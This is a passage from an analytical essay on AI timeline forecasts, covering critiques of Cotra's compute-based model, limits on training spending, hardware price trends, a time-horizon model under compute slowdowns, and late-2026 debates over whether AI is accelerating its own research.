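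Alexander also tries to test the horizons against evidence from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. He considers the shortest horizon ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR's horizon is the length of task a finished model can handle, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. Models trained largely to predict the next word, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, now complete tasks that take people a day or more. If anything, this is evidence against the long-horizon estimates.

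The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was just an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law continues. If computing gets cheaper indefinitely, any method eventually becomes affordable, even rerunning evolution. Alexander regards continued progress in chips as one background assumption among many, and expects AI to arrive before that assumption matters.

Both have a point, but about different dates. For advanced AI to arrive around 2030, computing needs to become perhaps four times cheaper, which hardly depends on how chips develop in the long run. For it to arrive in 2052, computing needs to become about 1,800 times cheaper than in 2025. If engineers reach the limits of energy efficiency, conventional chips could just about achieve that before the cost of electricity stops the decline. Cotra's full allowance for a millionfold reduction goes well beyond that. The criticism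 that mattered most turned out to be Nostalgebraist's passing remark that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn, co-author of the 2022 GPU study, objected that Cotra used single values for quantities such as the price halving time and the rate of algorithmic progress. He thought the model was overconfident because these should have been distributions that change over time. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the published distribution was still too narrow, with less than a 10% chance for dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Allowing algorithms to improve by 1.3× to 3× a year would have put dates from the mid-2030s to the early 2050s within the model's ordinary range.

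### Why spending has to slow down

Higher spending has increased AI's computing power more than cheaper chips have, but spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) estimated when that growth would have to stop. At the time, the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained entirely by playing against itself.

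Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. He suggested that the most anyone could pay for one experiment was $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share the government had spent on the Manhattan Project. If computing got ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, the trend would reach this limit in 5 to 6 years. A technology company able to spend $20 billion would be unable to keep up after about 4 years.

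The conversion has a small error: it subtracts a rate from a length of time. When this is corrected, the trend reaches the government's limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years. In either version, a threefold difference in how fast hardware prices fall moves the limit by only one year. Even a special chip that made computing a thousand times cheaper would have extended the trend by three or four years, because experiments growing tenfold a year would have used up the savings.

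The computing used in the largest AI experiments stopped growing tenfold a year before it reached the ceiling. Carey had expected that, if the trend continued, the largest experiments would reach the equivalent of simulating a human brain for 18 years by early 2022. That is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP on the median estimate he used, more than most of the Claude models of 2026 required. If tenfold yearly growth had continued, the largest run would now need about 3 × 10^32 FLOP and cost about $300 trillion at today's prices, or three years of the world's economic output.

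In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that growth in AI computing would slow for at least three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. It thought the slowdown might already have begun. It expected better hardware and algorithms to help, but probably not enough to offset the slowdown, and predicted that researchers would turn to application-specific methods, as they had with AlphaFold.

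CSET was right that physical computation could not keep growing tenfold a year. It has since grown about 3.6× a year, according to Epoch AI. The chip shortage was also real, and chips were hard to rent in the spring of 2026. But developers kept spending more on computing, and general-purpose language models became more dominant.

Spending is now much closer to Cotra's $300 billion cap on a single training run. Anthropic's entire computing budget is now close to $40 billion a year, and would reach $300 billion in less than two years if it kept growing 3.5× a year. A single run costs far less than a company's whole budget, so developers have some room to shift money towards larger runs. The length of runs can't keep growing for long either. At 1.5× a year, a three-month run would take less than two years to pass the limit of six and a half months that Sevilla and colleagues calculated.

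Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, nearly all further growth in physical computation has to come from cheaper hardware.

### What slower growth in computing would do

A slowdown in computing could also slow algorithmic research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how both slowdowns together would affect METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

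Their model has two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used for training, A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the computation used for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve.

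If experimental computation grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. Training and experiments draw on the same supply of research computing, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that the two grow together. They conclude that, on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon grows in proportion to research computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

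One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which computing grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For AI that can complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

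Whitfill and colleagues checked the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same methods. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and allowing for this lengthens the delays, with the one-week milestone slipping by seven years instead of two.

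These tests support only part of the model. For most of the results, Whitfill and colleagues estimated AI models' time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5× a year, agrees with Epoch AI's but has a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. The second equation leaves out researchers. When they added human labour in a rough calculation, halving the growth of computing cut the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%, so leaving out researchers makes little difference as long as they are human.

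Their forecast assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Using Epoch AI's factors, cheaper chips supply about a quarter of the growth in physical computation. If algorithms improve in proportion to computation, cheaper chips also account for about a quarter of algorithmic progress. Hardware's share of total progress is then about one quarter in this model, up from one seventh in the earlier breakdown.

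The share of computation growth that comes from cheaper hardware would rise much further after the spending boom. If spending grew 3% a year with the economy, training runs stopped getting longer and computation per dollar still grew 1.4× a year, physical computation would grow 1.44× a year. Cheaper hardware would account for more than nine-tenths of that growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon would then double about every two years instead of every seven months. If chips also stopped improving, doubling would take more than twenty years.

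The model allows such a standstill only because it excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research keep improving their own algorithms without needing more computation. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and limit their forecast to the period before any such feedback begins. As of late 2026, forecasters disagree about whether it has begun.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

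On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, though computation may still be the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The largest training run Cotra expected for 2025 was at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

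Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss, which is their error in predicting text before developers train them to solve problems, with an ability score that combines many benchmarks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their ability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1. The models with higher scores gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces what works. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, so these comparisons don't completely separate algorithms from hardware, but they are evidence against a forecast that considers only the size of pretraining.

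A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million at today's prices, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing. The company could afford such a run even if chips were ten times as expensive. Cheaper hardware mostly helps with other uses of computing, such as running experiments and answering customers. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training accounts for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing.

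Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar argument in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI is already speeding up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately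 slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Falling hardware prices have almost no effect on a forecast for a date this close. The group's simpler methods extend trends in how much AI helps researchers, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates. Its main model instead uses effective compute as the scale on which it places an AI able to replace a company's programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). But at Epoch AI's rates, a year's growth in effective compute would take only 14 months if computing stopped getting cheaper.

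The group's view of spending has changed more. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. Leaving aside AI's own contribution, they expected progress to slow further as training compute and the number of researchers grew less quickly. In their forecasts, AI's contribution now outweighs that slowdown.

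These dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, so its explanation of the acceleration deserves scrutiny. METR's report, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but didn't rule out more computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy them more computing. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

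Tadepalli models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under this formula, doubling research computing without changing labour speeds up progress by 37%. One year of hardware improvement, at 1.4× to 1.5×, speeds it up by 16–20%, which is noticeable but small next to the doubling METR reported.

Nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speedup, in which progress roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI's came in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, its acceleration is weak evidence that AI is improving itself, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. The timing fits this explanation well, but the explanation doesn't account for the signs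 that AI is also doing more of the research. Both causes could be at work.

Ege Erdil, who estimated the computation performed by evolution, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. The two agreed that the difference is not huge and that either figure is high enough for society to need a plan.

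If the price of computing fell tenfold every 5.8 to 8.2 years, a dollar would buy 50 to 260 times as much computation in 2040, 14 years from now, as it does today. Spending on the largest run could rise about 300-fold from $1 billion before reaching 1% of US GDP, so cheaper computing and larger budgets would contribute similar amounts to the growth in computation. A forecast of full automation around 2040 therefore depends partly on assumptions about how chips will improve in the 2030s, after transistors have stopped shrinking according to Epoch AI's hardware model.
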